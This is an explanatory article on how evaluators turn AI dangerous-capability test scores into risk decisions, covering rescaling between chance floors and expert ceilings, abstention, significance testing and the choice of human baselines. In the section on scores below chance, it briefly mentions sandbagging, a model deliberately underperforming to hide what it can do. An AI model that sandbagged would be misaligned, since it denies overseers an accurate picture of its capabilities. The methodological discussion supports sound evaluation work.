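# Choosing reference points when converting AI capability scores into risk thresholds

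## How a test score becomes a risk decision

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and outside specialists run these tests, often before a model's release, and companies use the results to decide what protections the model needs and whether to release it. Before anyone can act on a test's numerical score, they need to know whether it is high or low for their purpose. Evaluators judge this by comparing the score with reference points, which are scores whose meaning they already know.

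Suppose a model scores 45% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, where each question describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. If each question has four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the model knows something, though perhaps not much. If biologists who do such work average 38%, the model looks better than the typical expert. But if the people who study the danger conclude that a model would have to score 90% before its advice could get a novice through a harmful procedure, 45% looks comfortably low. All three comparisons can be true of the same score, so an evaluator who reports only one can make the model sound weak, alarming or safe.

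Both companies and outside groups run tests of this sort. OpenAI reports its safety testing in documents such as the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which lists the benchmark TroubleshootingBench, a multi-select test of virology troubleshooting and a set of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group got access to that OpenAI model on October 26 and delivered a final report on November 13, four days before the public release. One of the versions it tested had no biological safeguards. This matters when interpreting a score, because a model that refuses a question loses the mark even if it knows the answer.

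### Frontier safety frameworks

An AI company sets its rules for acting on a result in a frontier safety framework, a document that describes how the company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with such a document by the end of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

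An if-then commitment links a test result to a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the company names a capability in advance and promises a specific response if a model turns out to have it. For example, a company might promise to add security measures, controls on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the twelve companies in METR's survey also set conditions for halting development.

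These documents began as voluntary promises, but the law has started to require them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that the bill has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to support their compliance with the EU AI Act, commits signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. Companies still have wide freedom under that wording to choose their reference points.

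### From score to safeguards

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start with the decision, then work out who might cause harm and how, which capability would make the critical difference to that person, and at what level it becomes dangerous, before designing the test. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack the critical infrastructure they work for. The critical capability is moving from one computer to others inside the network while still running malicious code. The paper sets the dangerous level at code that achieves this and causes damage 10% of the time. Although 10% would be a very low exam score, it may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

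When results arrive, the evaluator travels the same road in the other direction:

1. The model gets a raw score, here 45%.
2. The evaluator compares it with reference points, such as the 25% from guessing and the 38% from experts.
3. The evaluator checks it against a cut-off, the score on this test that counts as evidence that the model may have reached a dangerous level.
4. People at the company weigh that result with other evidence and judge whether the model has reached the level that the framework describes.
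5. If it has, or if they cannot rule it out, the company applies the safeguards that go with that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a recent public example of the later steps. The company first judged that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations, it announced on September 1 that it now believed Astra met that level, the first of its models to do so. The designation required stronger safeguards. Companies have also acted on weaker evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers reported in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

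### The rescaling formula

Comparison is the step with the most hidden choices in it. One way to bring them into the open is to place the raw score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is the score that counts as none of the capability. It is often the chance level, meaning the score that guessing would earn given the answer format and the scoring rule. The ceiling is the score that counts as the whole of the capability. It might be full marks, or it might be an expert baseline, a summary (the mean, for instance) of how qualified people scored on the same test. With x for the model's score, f for the floor and c for the ceiling:

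rescaled score = (x − f) / (c − f)

A model at the floor gets 0 and a model at the ceiling gets 1.

For the invented model, with guessing as the floor and full marks as the ceiling, the sum is (45 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20/75, or about 0.27. The model has covered roughly a quarter of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. Now suppose that a panel of specialists averages 60% and the evaluator makes that the ceiling instead. The sum becomes (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 20/35, or about 0.57, and the model is more than halfway to expert level. Not one of its answers has changed. (With the weaker experts from the opening example, who average 38%, the result is 20/13, about 1.54. Nothing in the formula stops a score from passing 1.)

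When the ceiling is full marks, the rescaled score is the share of questions whose answers the model knows, assuming it guesses blindly at the rest. If that share is k, the model's expected score is 100k + 25(1 − k), or 25 + 75k. Setting this equal to 45 gives k = 0.27, which matches the rescaled score. Real models seldom divide so cleanly into knowing and guessing. As Gekker and colleagues point out, a model can also reach the right option by eliminating wrong ones, and such partial knowledge earns more than 25% without amounting to knowing the answer.

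Rescaling is a straight-line conversion, so it does not change whether a model reaches a cut-off if the cut-off goes through the same formula as the score. But the result can change if someone states the cut-off in rescaled units and then changes the ceiling. For example, "halfway from guessing to the ceiling" means a raw score of 62.5% if the ceiling is full marks, but 42.5% if the ceiling is the specialists' 60%. A model that scores 45% would reach the cut-off only with the lower ceiling.

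A low ceiling also magnifies noise. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of about 5 percentage points. That error is 0.07 on the scale that ends at full marks and 0.14 on the scale that ends at 60%. The 0.14 does not include the uncertainty in the specialists' average.

The formula depends on three assumptions, the simplest of which is that the ceiling is higher than the floor. If experts average 25% on a four-option test, the same as chance, the denominator is zero and the rescaled score is undefined.

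It also assumes that both reference points come from the same conditions as the model's score, with the same questions, answer format and scoring rule, and comparable time and tools. A chance level of 25% applies to a multiple-choice test but not to an open-ended one, where guessing scores close to zero. With c at 100, the model's 45% on open-ended questions rescales to 0.45 if f is 0, but to 0.27 if f is wrongly left at 25. If the specialists worked from memory while the model could search the web, their 60% is probably too low a ceiling. If they had averaged 75% with a search engine, the model's rescaled score would be 0.40 instead of 0.57.

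The remaining assumption, which is harder to check, is that equal steps in score mean roughly equal steps in ability, so that going from 25% to 45% is about as large an advance as going from 45% to 65%. Pass-or-fail marking can easily break this assumption. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that simulates 90% of a procedure correctly, fails at the last step and scores zero. On a test full of such tasks, successive models could improve a great deal while the score barely moved, and then a small further gain could raise it sharply. A rescaled 0.57 therefore gives a position between two known scores, not a percentage of an expert's ability. Any stronger interpretation needs evidence about how scores relate to ability across the test's range.

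### Capability thresholds and cut-offs

People use the word "threshold" for two things that are worth keeping apart. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt, and most companies put it in words, such as meaningful help to novices who want to make a known biological weapon. A cut-off is a number on one particular test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the distinction: the company uses evaluations to "indicate when the identified capability thresholds may have been reached", and leaves the finding itself to people. (The details of that version may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way.)

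Each cut-off therefore applies to only one test and one capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one group of evaluations for the "High" biological level, another for the "Critical" level, and a third that is only informational. A score that is strong evidence about the lower level may be almost no evidence about the higher one.

A few companies come close to defining their risk thresholds as test scores, and METR singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on benchmark numbers. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the ground that risk assessment for frontier AI is still young and needs the flexibility. Gekker and colleagues want experts to be able to agree, on seeing the results, whether a model has exceeded the threshold, and they want any disagreement about its meaning to happen at the design stage. A threshold stated only in words tends to postpone that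 disagreement until a release depends on the outcome, while a purely numerical one settles it early but may rely on a precise measurement of the wrong thing. Stating the threshold in words and choosing a cut-off score in advance avoids the worst of both problems, provided that someone records why that score represents those words.

A test score can still misrepresent a model's risk. If the test questions were in its training data, the model can reach the cut-off by recalling the answers, without having the capability. A model tested without internet access can score below the cut-off, even though a real attacker would have internet access and might get dangerous help from the model.

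A test score is an indirect measure of capability, and a capability threshold is an indirect limit on risk. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds better in principle, but recommend that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a capability threshold mostly captures whether harm is possible, and often neglects outside circumstances, such as who the attackers are, that affect how likely the harm is.

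### Comparing with people or with a fixed standard

Educational testers distinguish norm-referenced scores, which compare a candidate with other people, from criterion-referenced scores, which show whether the candidate can do a specified thing. A runner's place in a marathon is norm-referenced because it depends on who else ran, whereas a driving test is criterion-referenced because the standard stays the same however well other candidates do. In the invented case, comparing the model's 45% with the experts' 38% is norm-referenced, and comparing it with the 90% that would enable harm is criterion-referenced.

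Norm-based comparison is usually easier to carry out, since an evaluator can recruit experts and give them the test. But a model's beating the experts implies danger only if people who score 38% can do the harmful thing or guide someone else through it. That may be true if the questions are so obscure that competent biologists fail most of them, in which case the expert baseline is informative. If the test leaves out something the harmful task requires, such as manual skill, a high score shows less than it seems to. Standard-based comparison addresses the risk directly, but it requires knowing how scores on the test relate to real-world success, which is hard to find out. Gekker and colleagues accept deriving a capability threshold either from an unacceptable level of risk or from a baseline such as what attackers can already do.

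Baselines can also change over time. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If each company asks only whether its new model is much riskier than the last one, total risk can rise substantially while every comparison looks reassuring, a pattern they liken to a frog in slowly heating water. One defence is to fix the baseline's date. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model released in 2026 cannot look harmless just because its predecessors were already helpful.

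## Setting the floor: what guessing would score

Evaluators usually set the floor of the rescaling formula at the chance level. A mistake here affects every rescaled score. A dangerous model looks weaker than it is if the floor is too high, and lucky guesses are counted as knowledge if it is too low. The chance level depends on the answer format and the marking rule, so evaluators can calculate it before testing any model.

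### Chance levels by format

The general method is to list the answers a guesser might give, multiply the marks for each answer by the probability of giving it, and add up the results. For common formats, the sum reduces to a short formula.

| Format and marking rule | Chance level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer among m options | 1/m | 4 options: 25% |
| Yes/no, or a choice between two items | 1/2 | 50% |
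| Select all that apply, all-or-nothing marking | 1/2^m | 5 options: 3.1% |
| The same, when the question states that k options are right | k!(m − k)!/m! | 2 of 5 options: 10% |
| Select all that apply, equal credit for each option marked correctly | 1/2 | 50% |
| Free response with N equally plausible answers | 1/N | whole number from 0 to 999: 0.1% |

If questions differ in their number of options, the evaluator should average the chance levels, not the option counts. On a test where half the questions have four options and half have ten, guessing earns 17.5% on average. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, seven, gives 14.3%, which is too low.

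The select-all formulas assume that the guesser ticks each option with a probability of one half. Partial credit can greatly change the floor. Suppose two of five options are right. Under all-or-nothing marking, guessing scores 3.1%. Another rule subtracts wrong ticks from right ones, divides by the number of right options, and raises any negative result to zero. Guessing scores 10.9% under that rule. If each option is marked separately, with credit for leaving wrong ones blank, guessing scores 50%. An evaluator who uses a floor from a paper with a different marking rule could be wrong by more than 40 points on identical questions.

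Free-response questions usually have a floor near zero, but if a task has only ten possible answers, a guesser has a 10% chance of success. Repeated attempts raise the floor. If each independent attempt has a chance g of success, the chance of at least one success in t attempts is 1 − (1 − g)^t, so someone guessing ten times at 10% succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Formulas are little help when graders give partial marks for an essay or a laboratory plan, because a vague answer full of standard advice may earn several points. The evaluator can measure that floor by mixing answers deliberately written without substance in with the real ones and seeing what marks they get.

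### When simple strategies beat random guessing

A coin toss earns 50% on a yes/no test whatever the mix of answers, but a model that always answers "no" earns 70% if "no" is right 70% of the time. On that test, a score of 68% is 18 points above chance and still worse than a fixed habit. The best constant answer is the better floor here: find the most common correct answer and use its share of the questions. The same check works for multiple choice, where the right answer might be option C 31% of the time instead of 25%. Shuffling the options fixes that problem at its source. (Other metrics, such as F1 and average precision, need floors of their own, which also depend on the mix of cases.)

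Guessers can also exploit clues within a question. The right option may be longer or more carefully qualified than the others, or two of the four options may be absurd. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calls this weakness "guessing vulnerability". The term covers random, heuristic and semi-informed guessing, and the paper's examples include small answer spaces, obvious eliminations and prompts that accidentally narrow the plausible answers.

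One way to measure the effect is to show a model only the answer options, without the questions. Suppose it scores 38% on a four-option test. With 38% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the earlier example's raw score of 45% rescales to (45 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 0.11, instead of 0.27. Clues in the answer options could therefore account for most of the apparent knowledge.

But a model may also do well without seeing the question because it knows the subject. If only one of four statements about a virus is true, recognising it takes knowledge of virology. An options-only floor would subtract that knowledge along with the test-taking tricks, and make the model look safer than it is. Using clues such as an option's length or position takes no knowledge of the subject. For a safety decision, it makes sense to calculate the rescaled score with the plain chance level and report the options-only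 result beside it, unless the evaluator can show that the clues the model used have nothing to do with the subject.

### Scores below chance

A model can score lower than a guesser if it leaves questions unanswered and the marking rule counts them as wrong. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 models against yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. Its biology tests include two parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark of research skills. SuppQA covers the supplementary files of scientific papers, and DbQA covers the contents of biological databases. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32b scored lower than a guesser would on both, with 1.2% on SuppQA and 5.6% on DbQA.

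No plausible number of options explains this. Guessing would average 1.2% only if each question had about 83 options, and 5.6% only if each had about 18. The model also doesn't have general trouble with multiple-choice science questions. In the same report, it scored 49.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions with four options each.

Abstention is the most likely explanation for the low scores. LAB-Bench questions include an option for insufficient information, and a model that cannot open the files or search the databases has good reason to choose it. Accuracy over all questions counts that choice as an error. If a model attempts a share a of the questions and gets a share q of those right, its overall score is a × q. If it guesses among four substantive options, q is 25%, so a score of 1.2% would mean that it attempted about 5% of the questions, and 5.6% would mean about 22%. However,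 safety refusals, or answers that the marking software failed to read, would lower the score in the same way. Separating these causes requires a count of each kind of response.

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the SuppQA score rescales to −0.32. If the model declined nearly every question, the test revealed very little about what it knows, so the negative score is not strong evidence of safety. Replacing the score with zero would hide this problem, and averaging it with other biology scores would lower the average for a reason unrelated to ability.

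A model that answers every question can also score below chance through bad luck. If the gap is too large for luck, something is steering the model towards wrong answers, such as options written to match a common misconception. The model might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to hide what it can do. A very low score on a yes/no test is then evidence that the model has information about the correct answers, because reversing the answers of a model that gets only 20% right would give 80%.

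### Three remedies for abstention

When a model declines some questions, evaluators can force an answer, leave those questions out or correct the score with an estimate. These remedies can give very different results. For example, on a four-option test of 100 questions, a model might get 50 right, get 20 wrong and decline 30. That rate of abstention is realistic. Mohl and colleagues cite an audit by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which one model refused roughly 30% of its tasks.

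| Treatment of the 30 declined questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 50% |
| Credit them at the chance level | 57.5% |
| Force answers, if the model knows half of them and guesses the rest | 69% |
| Leave them out | 71% |
| Credit them with full marks | 80% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the model passes or fails according to the treatment.

Evaluators can force an answer by removing the option to decline or by telling the model that it must choose. This restores the ordinary chance level, so the rescaling formula works as intended. The method suits a model that abstains because it is unsure, but it adds noise from guessing. It also hides a skill that may matter in practice, since a model that abstains when unsure is more useful to a novice than one that invents a procedure. If the model keeps refusing, the method fails, and evaluators need a version without the safeguards, like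 the one SecureBio had of GPT-6.2 Astra. Another early version, with only OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Its capability score would have been zero, although the underlying model was the same.

Accuracy on attempted questions is the number right divided by the number attempted, here 50/70. This is a fair estimate for the whole test only if the declined questions were no harder than the others. If a model abstains when unsure, it attempts the easier questions, and the figure overstates its ability. But if a model refuses the most hazardous questions for safety reasons and knows those answers particularly well, accuracy on the rest understates the danger. The figure is also erratic when attempts are few. For example, a model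 that tries four questions and gets three right scores 75%. Evaluators should therefore always report coverage, the share of questions attempted, alongside this accuracy.

A refusal-corrected score gives each declined question an estimated mark. If the model gets C questions right out of n and declines R, the corrected score is (C + gR)/n, where g is the assumed success rate on the declined questions. Setting g at the chance level assumes the model could only have guessed on those questions, while setting it at the model's accuracy on attempted questions gives 71%, the same as leaving the declined questions out. Setting g to 1 assumes the model would have answered them all correctly. That is surely too generous as an estimate, but it gives a useful upper limit. If the cut-off were 90%, the model in the example would stay below it even with g at 1.

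A correction can also create false trends. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it warned that scores can underestimate capability because its models are trained to refuse some biological requests. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on that release, argues that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores were probably artefacts of the adjustment for refusals. This is unproven, but readers could check it if developers published the uncorrected score, the refusal rate and the value of g for the new and old models.

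Test designers can also reduce the problem in advance by scoring wrong answers lower than blank ones. On a question with m options, a penalty of 1/(m − 1) marks for each wrong answer brings the average score for blind guessing down to zero, the same as for a blank answer. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics, introduced negative scoring in October to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. Guessing earns almost nothing on such problems, so under this rule a system that always submits something can finish below one that submits nothing. The penalty also introduces a bias, because two models with equal knowledge can get different scores if one guesses more readily when unsure.

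### Testing whether a score differs from chance

Once the floor is right, the evaluator can ask whether the model's score is further from it than luck would explain. With x for the score, f for the chance level (both as fractions) and n for the number of independent questions, the test statistic is

z = (x − f) / √(f(1 − f)/n)

The denominator is the score's standard error if the model were guessing. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as statistically significant, because guessing produces a z that extreme only about 5% of the time.

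GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score at the chance level of 25% has a standard error of 3.1 points. In Shanghai AI Lab's results, Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, scored 25.2%, about what guessing would produce. Qwen-2.5-7b scored 34.3%, about 3 standard errors above chance, so its score almost certainly reflects some knowledge or the use of clues.

The formula is unreliable when the expected number of lucky answers is very small. The same report has Llama-3.1-8b at 6.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That is only two right answers out of 30, but an exact calculation with the binomial distribution puts the probability of guessing two or more at about 1 in 2,300. A score of 6.7% is therefore strong evidence against guessing on this test, while 25.2% on GPQA Diamond is no evidence at all. (The AIME result does not rule out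 that the model remembered the answers from its training data.)

### TASTE: a best score near the edge of chance

A harder case is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher, reporting strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and it treats that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

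Random guessing should get half the pairs right. The test presented each pair in both orders, so always choosing the first proposal would also score exactly 50%. This precaution mattered because reversing the order changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest scored about 41%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. The standard error at chance is √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 points, so Fable 5 was about 1.9 standard errors above 50%. Baig and colleagues describe it as "narrowly above chance", but 60% is just short of the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is 60.2%, so the model's unrounded score could be on either side of it.

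Two features of the study weaken the evidence further. The 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent. If they carried as much information as 60 independent pairs, the standard error would be 6.5 points and Fable 5 would be only 1.5 standard errors above chance. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing this well would be roughly 40%.

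Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more computation for reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, it scored 69%, about 3.3 standard errors above chance. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right, well below half. A possible explanation in the paper is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs. A near-chance total can thus combine real skill on one kind of case with a systematic error on another, although 18 pairs are too few to measure the error precisely.

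With 50% as the floor and the human estimate of 77% as the ceiling, Fable 5's rescaled score is (60 − 50)/(77 − 50), or 0.37. The standard error is about 0.19 even if the human figure is exact, so the result is compatible with Fable 5 having anywhere from almost none to about three quarters of the human advantage over guessing.

The human figure also needs care. It measures how often scores from researchers outside the original discussion agreed with the benchmark's answers across 85 of the pairs. That agreement is about 5 standard errors above chance, but it depends on careful selection. Before discussion, and with judgments of every confidence level included, agreement was 53%. The models had no discussion stage, and in the online comments on *TASTE*, one of the authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

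The lowest model score, about 41%, is consistent with guessing. On 92 pairs, bad luck is an unlikely explanation only for scores below about 40%. Even then, the natural conclusion would be that the model consistently prefers something the researchers did not, as with the pairs that share a question.

A result that does not differ significantly from chance is weak evidence of safety if the test is small. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score significantly above chance on 92 independent pairs only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 190 pairs. To show that a model is below a cut-off, an evaluator should calculate a confidence interval, the range of true accuracies compatible with the result, and check that its upper end is below the cut-off. For a model that scores 50% on TASTE, the interval extends to about 60%, so the result can rule out a true accuracy of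 70% but not one of 58%.

### What quality checklists ask for

Published checklists for benchmark developers cover much of the information that these calculations need. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assesses 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from the research literature and from interviews with policymakers, developers and other users. Its design criteria include the metric's floor and ceiling, human performance and random performance. Listing the floor separately from random performance is useful because the two can differ. On a four-option test, the lowest possible score is 0%, but random performance is 25%.

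They also ask developers to report statistical significance, which they found most of the benchmarks did not do. They suggest designing benchmarks to reliably detect a 1% improvement, but small tests fall far short of this. On TASTE, a single pair is worth 1.1 points, and reducing the standard error at chance to 1 point would take 2,500 independent pairs.

If models can abstain or earn partial credit, developers should report the score for random guessing together with the marking rule behind it, the highest score possible from giving the same answer to every question, and how they count refusals.

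Some problems appear only in the record of what a model did during the test. For tests in which models use tools over many steps, Mohl and colleagues turned items from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist into automated searches of these records, including a search for successful guessing. They also calculated that human reviewers who catch 80% of violations must read about 75 records and find none before they can confidently say that fewer than 5% of the records contain one.

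## Measuring human experts: who, how many, and which statistic

An evaluator can calculate the chance level but has to test people to get an expert baseline. The evaluator decides who counts as an expert, which questions they answer, how long they have, what tools they may use and how much they are paid, and then chooses one statistic to summarize their scores. Any of these choices can move the baseline by ten points or more. A baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and one that is too high delays the warning.

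### Four baselines in biology and chemistry

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, remark that many of the questions resemble a science quiz. Shanghai AI Lab uses expert baselines of 60.5% for biology and 43.3% for chemistry, which reportedly come from only two experts working without outside resources. Such details are easily lost when others cite a figure. For example, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives 60% only as the "baseline set by human experts".

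OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from laboratory protocols that PhD scientists had used themselves. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the scientists wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols, and each question described a mistake and the failed result. Twelve other PhD experts took the test. OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, which is a cut-off in the sense used here.

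*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents (models that can run software and work through many steps) on designing DNA fragments, evading the screening of DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task, spending 175 hours in total. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, 221 of which include an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. How far this score is from chance depends on the answer format.

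| Test | Human panel | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Reportedly two experts | 60.5% (biology), 43.3% (chemistry) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD scientists | 80th percentile of 36.4% |
| ABC-Bench | 9 to 13 biologists per task | Means of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists, each within their specialties | Mean of 22.1% |

The last column doesn't rank the tests by difficulty, because the experts took them under different conditions. Virologists might well have scored above 22.1% with an easier answer format, and the WMDP experts might have scored above 60.5% with a search engine.

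### Who counts as an expert

Liu and colleagues say there is no consensus on who qualifies as an expert. They required a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience, along with at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming. Even so, several submissions contained coding errors. The baseline describes biologists who can program, and may be a poor guide to how an excellent molecular biologist who can't program would perform.

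SecureBio set a lower minimum of one year of graduate-level virology research, though its recruits averaged nearly six. It found many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. People who go to conferences and volunteer for a difficult test may differ from virologists in general, and it is hard to guess whether that would raise or lower their scores.

Specialty can matter as much as seniority. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of explanatory reasoning in chemistry that is not specific to weapons, eight chemists answered the same 600 wide-ranging questions. They averaged 73.3%, but one scored 94.1% on questions in his own specialty. An evaluator who gave each chemist only questions in their specialty could have measured a much higher baseline from the same people.

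Whether the broad average or the specialty score is more useful depends on the situation the evaluator has in mind. A novice who knows one chemist will take that chemist's advice on everything, including subjects the chemist knows poorly, so the broad average is the natural comparison. A well-connected group can find the right specialist for each problem, so the specialty score is more relevant.

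Matching questions to specialties also makes comparison harder, because the model answers the whole test and each person answers only part of it. SecureBio therefore compared models with each virologist on the questions that virologist was given. The result is a percentile (the share of virologists the model beat) that doesn't depend on whether one person happened to get harder questions than another.

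### Time, tools and pay

ABC-Bench allowed participants up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished, or $40 an hour for someone who used the full time. Payment depended on "reasonable effort", not the score. The benchmark prohibited AI assistance, and Liu and colleagues checked compliance by using screenshots and comparing submissions with model-written answers.

Liu and colleagues suspect that their own baseline is too low. Most experts would design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, but the test presented the task as a coding problem because that suits AI agents. They also think that with early feedback, some participants would have spent less time on background research and more on checking their work.

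Requiring people and models to use identical tools isolates ability, but it may handicap the people. Liu and colleagues favour letting each side use its usual tools in future work, which shows what an expert can actually accomplish. This seems right for a safety decision, because the concern is whether a model can stand in for an expert who has their usual software.

A controlled experiment on vision tests suggests how much testing conditions affect human accuracy. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,136 answers from 153 people to 960 questions about images, drawn from ten existing benchmarks. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after it. Accuracy across the ten benchmarks was 66.9% in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the gap reached 24 points.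 Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who saw the image for only 80 milliseconds, and six beat people who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time.

The answer format had an effect of similar size. On a subset of the questions, restoring the original answer options, up to five instead of two, lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Much of that drop reflects the lower chance level, but an evaluator who ignored the change of format would still have the wrong baseline.

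Nobody has run the same experiment on dangerous-capability tests, and an 80-millisecond glimpse has no obvious equivalent in virology. But when a single task can take an afternoon, experts' time limits and their access to search engines and design software plausibly matter at least as much.

### Mean, median, percentile, best score or consensus

Suppose ten experts take a four-option test and score 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 38, 50, 50 and 68%. The model from the opening example scores 45%, and the floor is 25%.

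| Statistic | Baseline | Model's rescaled score | What matching the baseline means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 33% | 2.50 | The model does as well as the middle of the panel |
| Mean | 38% | 1.54 | The model does as well, on average, as a panel member picked at random |
| 80th percentile | 50% | 0.80 | The model does at least as well as about four in five of the panel |
| Best score | 68% | 0.47 | The model does as well as the strongest person who took part |

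The model is either well past expert level or less than halfway there, and all four baselines come from the same ten people.

Each statistic suits a different threat model. The mean fits when an attacker's main obstacle is having no ordinary expert to ask, because a model scoring at the mean would give advice of about the same quality. The median is similar, but one or two exceptional scores hardly change it. The 80th percentile suits an attacker who would otherwise seek out a good adviser. It also gives some protection when several panel members make little effort, since their scores hardly affect it. This is a practical argument for OpenAI's choice, although testing the panel well is better than using a higher percentile to make up for poor testing.

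The best score is the least stable of the four because it rises with the size of the panel. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of five people will average about 57% and the best of fifty about 74%. An evaluator could raise the threshold for concern by that much just by recruiting more people of the same ability.

ABC-Bench shows how much these statistics can differ. Liu and colleagues report a mean expert score of 0.33 on the DNA fragment task, along with each model's percentile among the 12 experts. A rough reconstruction from those percentiles puts seven experts near 0, four near 0.75 and one at 1, which matches the published mean and standard error. If it is right, the median is about 0, the 80th percentile is about 0.75, the best score is 1, and nobody scored close to the mean. The panel apparently included some people who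 could do the task and more who could not, and the mean mostly reflects the proportion of each.

It helps an evaluator to know why seven people on such a panel failed. If most competent biologists can't do the task, a model that can do it has a rare skill. But if the seven were good biologists who struggled with Python, beating the median is very little evidence of a model's ability in biology. Publishing each person's score anonymously would at least let readers see how the scores were split.

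A group consensus is a different kind of baseline because it combines people's answers before marking them. In *ChemExplain*, at least five of the eight chemists chose the labelled answer on 94.0% of the questions, while individual chemists averaged 73.3%. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If each chemist had an independent 73.3% chance on every question, five or more would be right on about 86% of them. The actual figure was higher, so the errors were spread more evenly across the questions than they would be by chance, as one would expect if the chemists had different specialties. Two or three chemists missed the answer on 414 questions, and on 321 of those they chose different wrong options.

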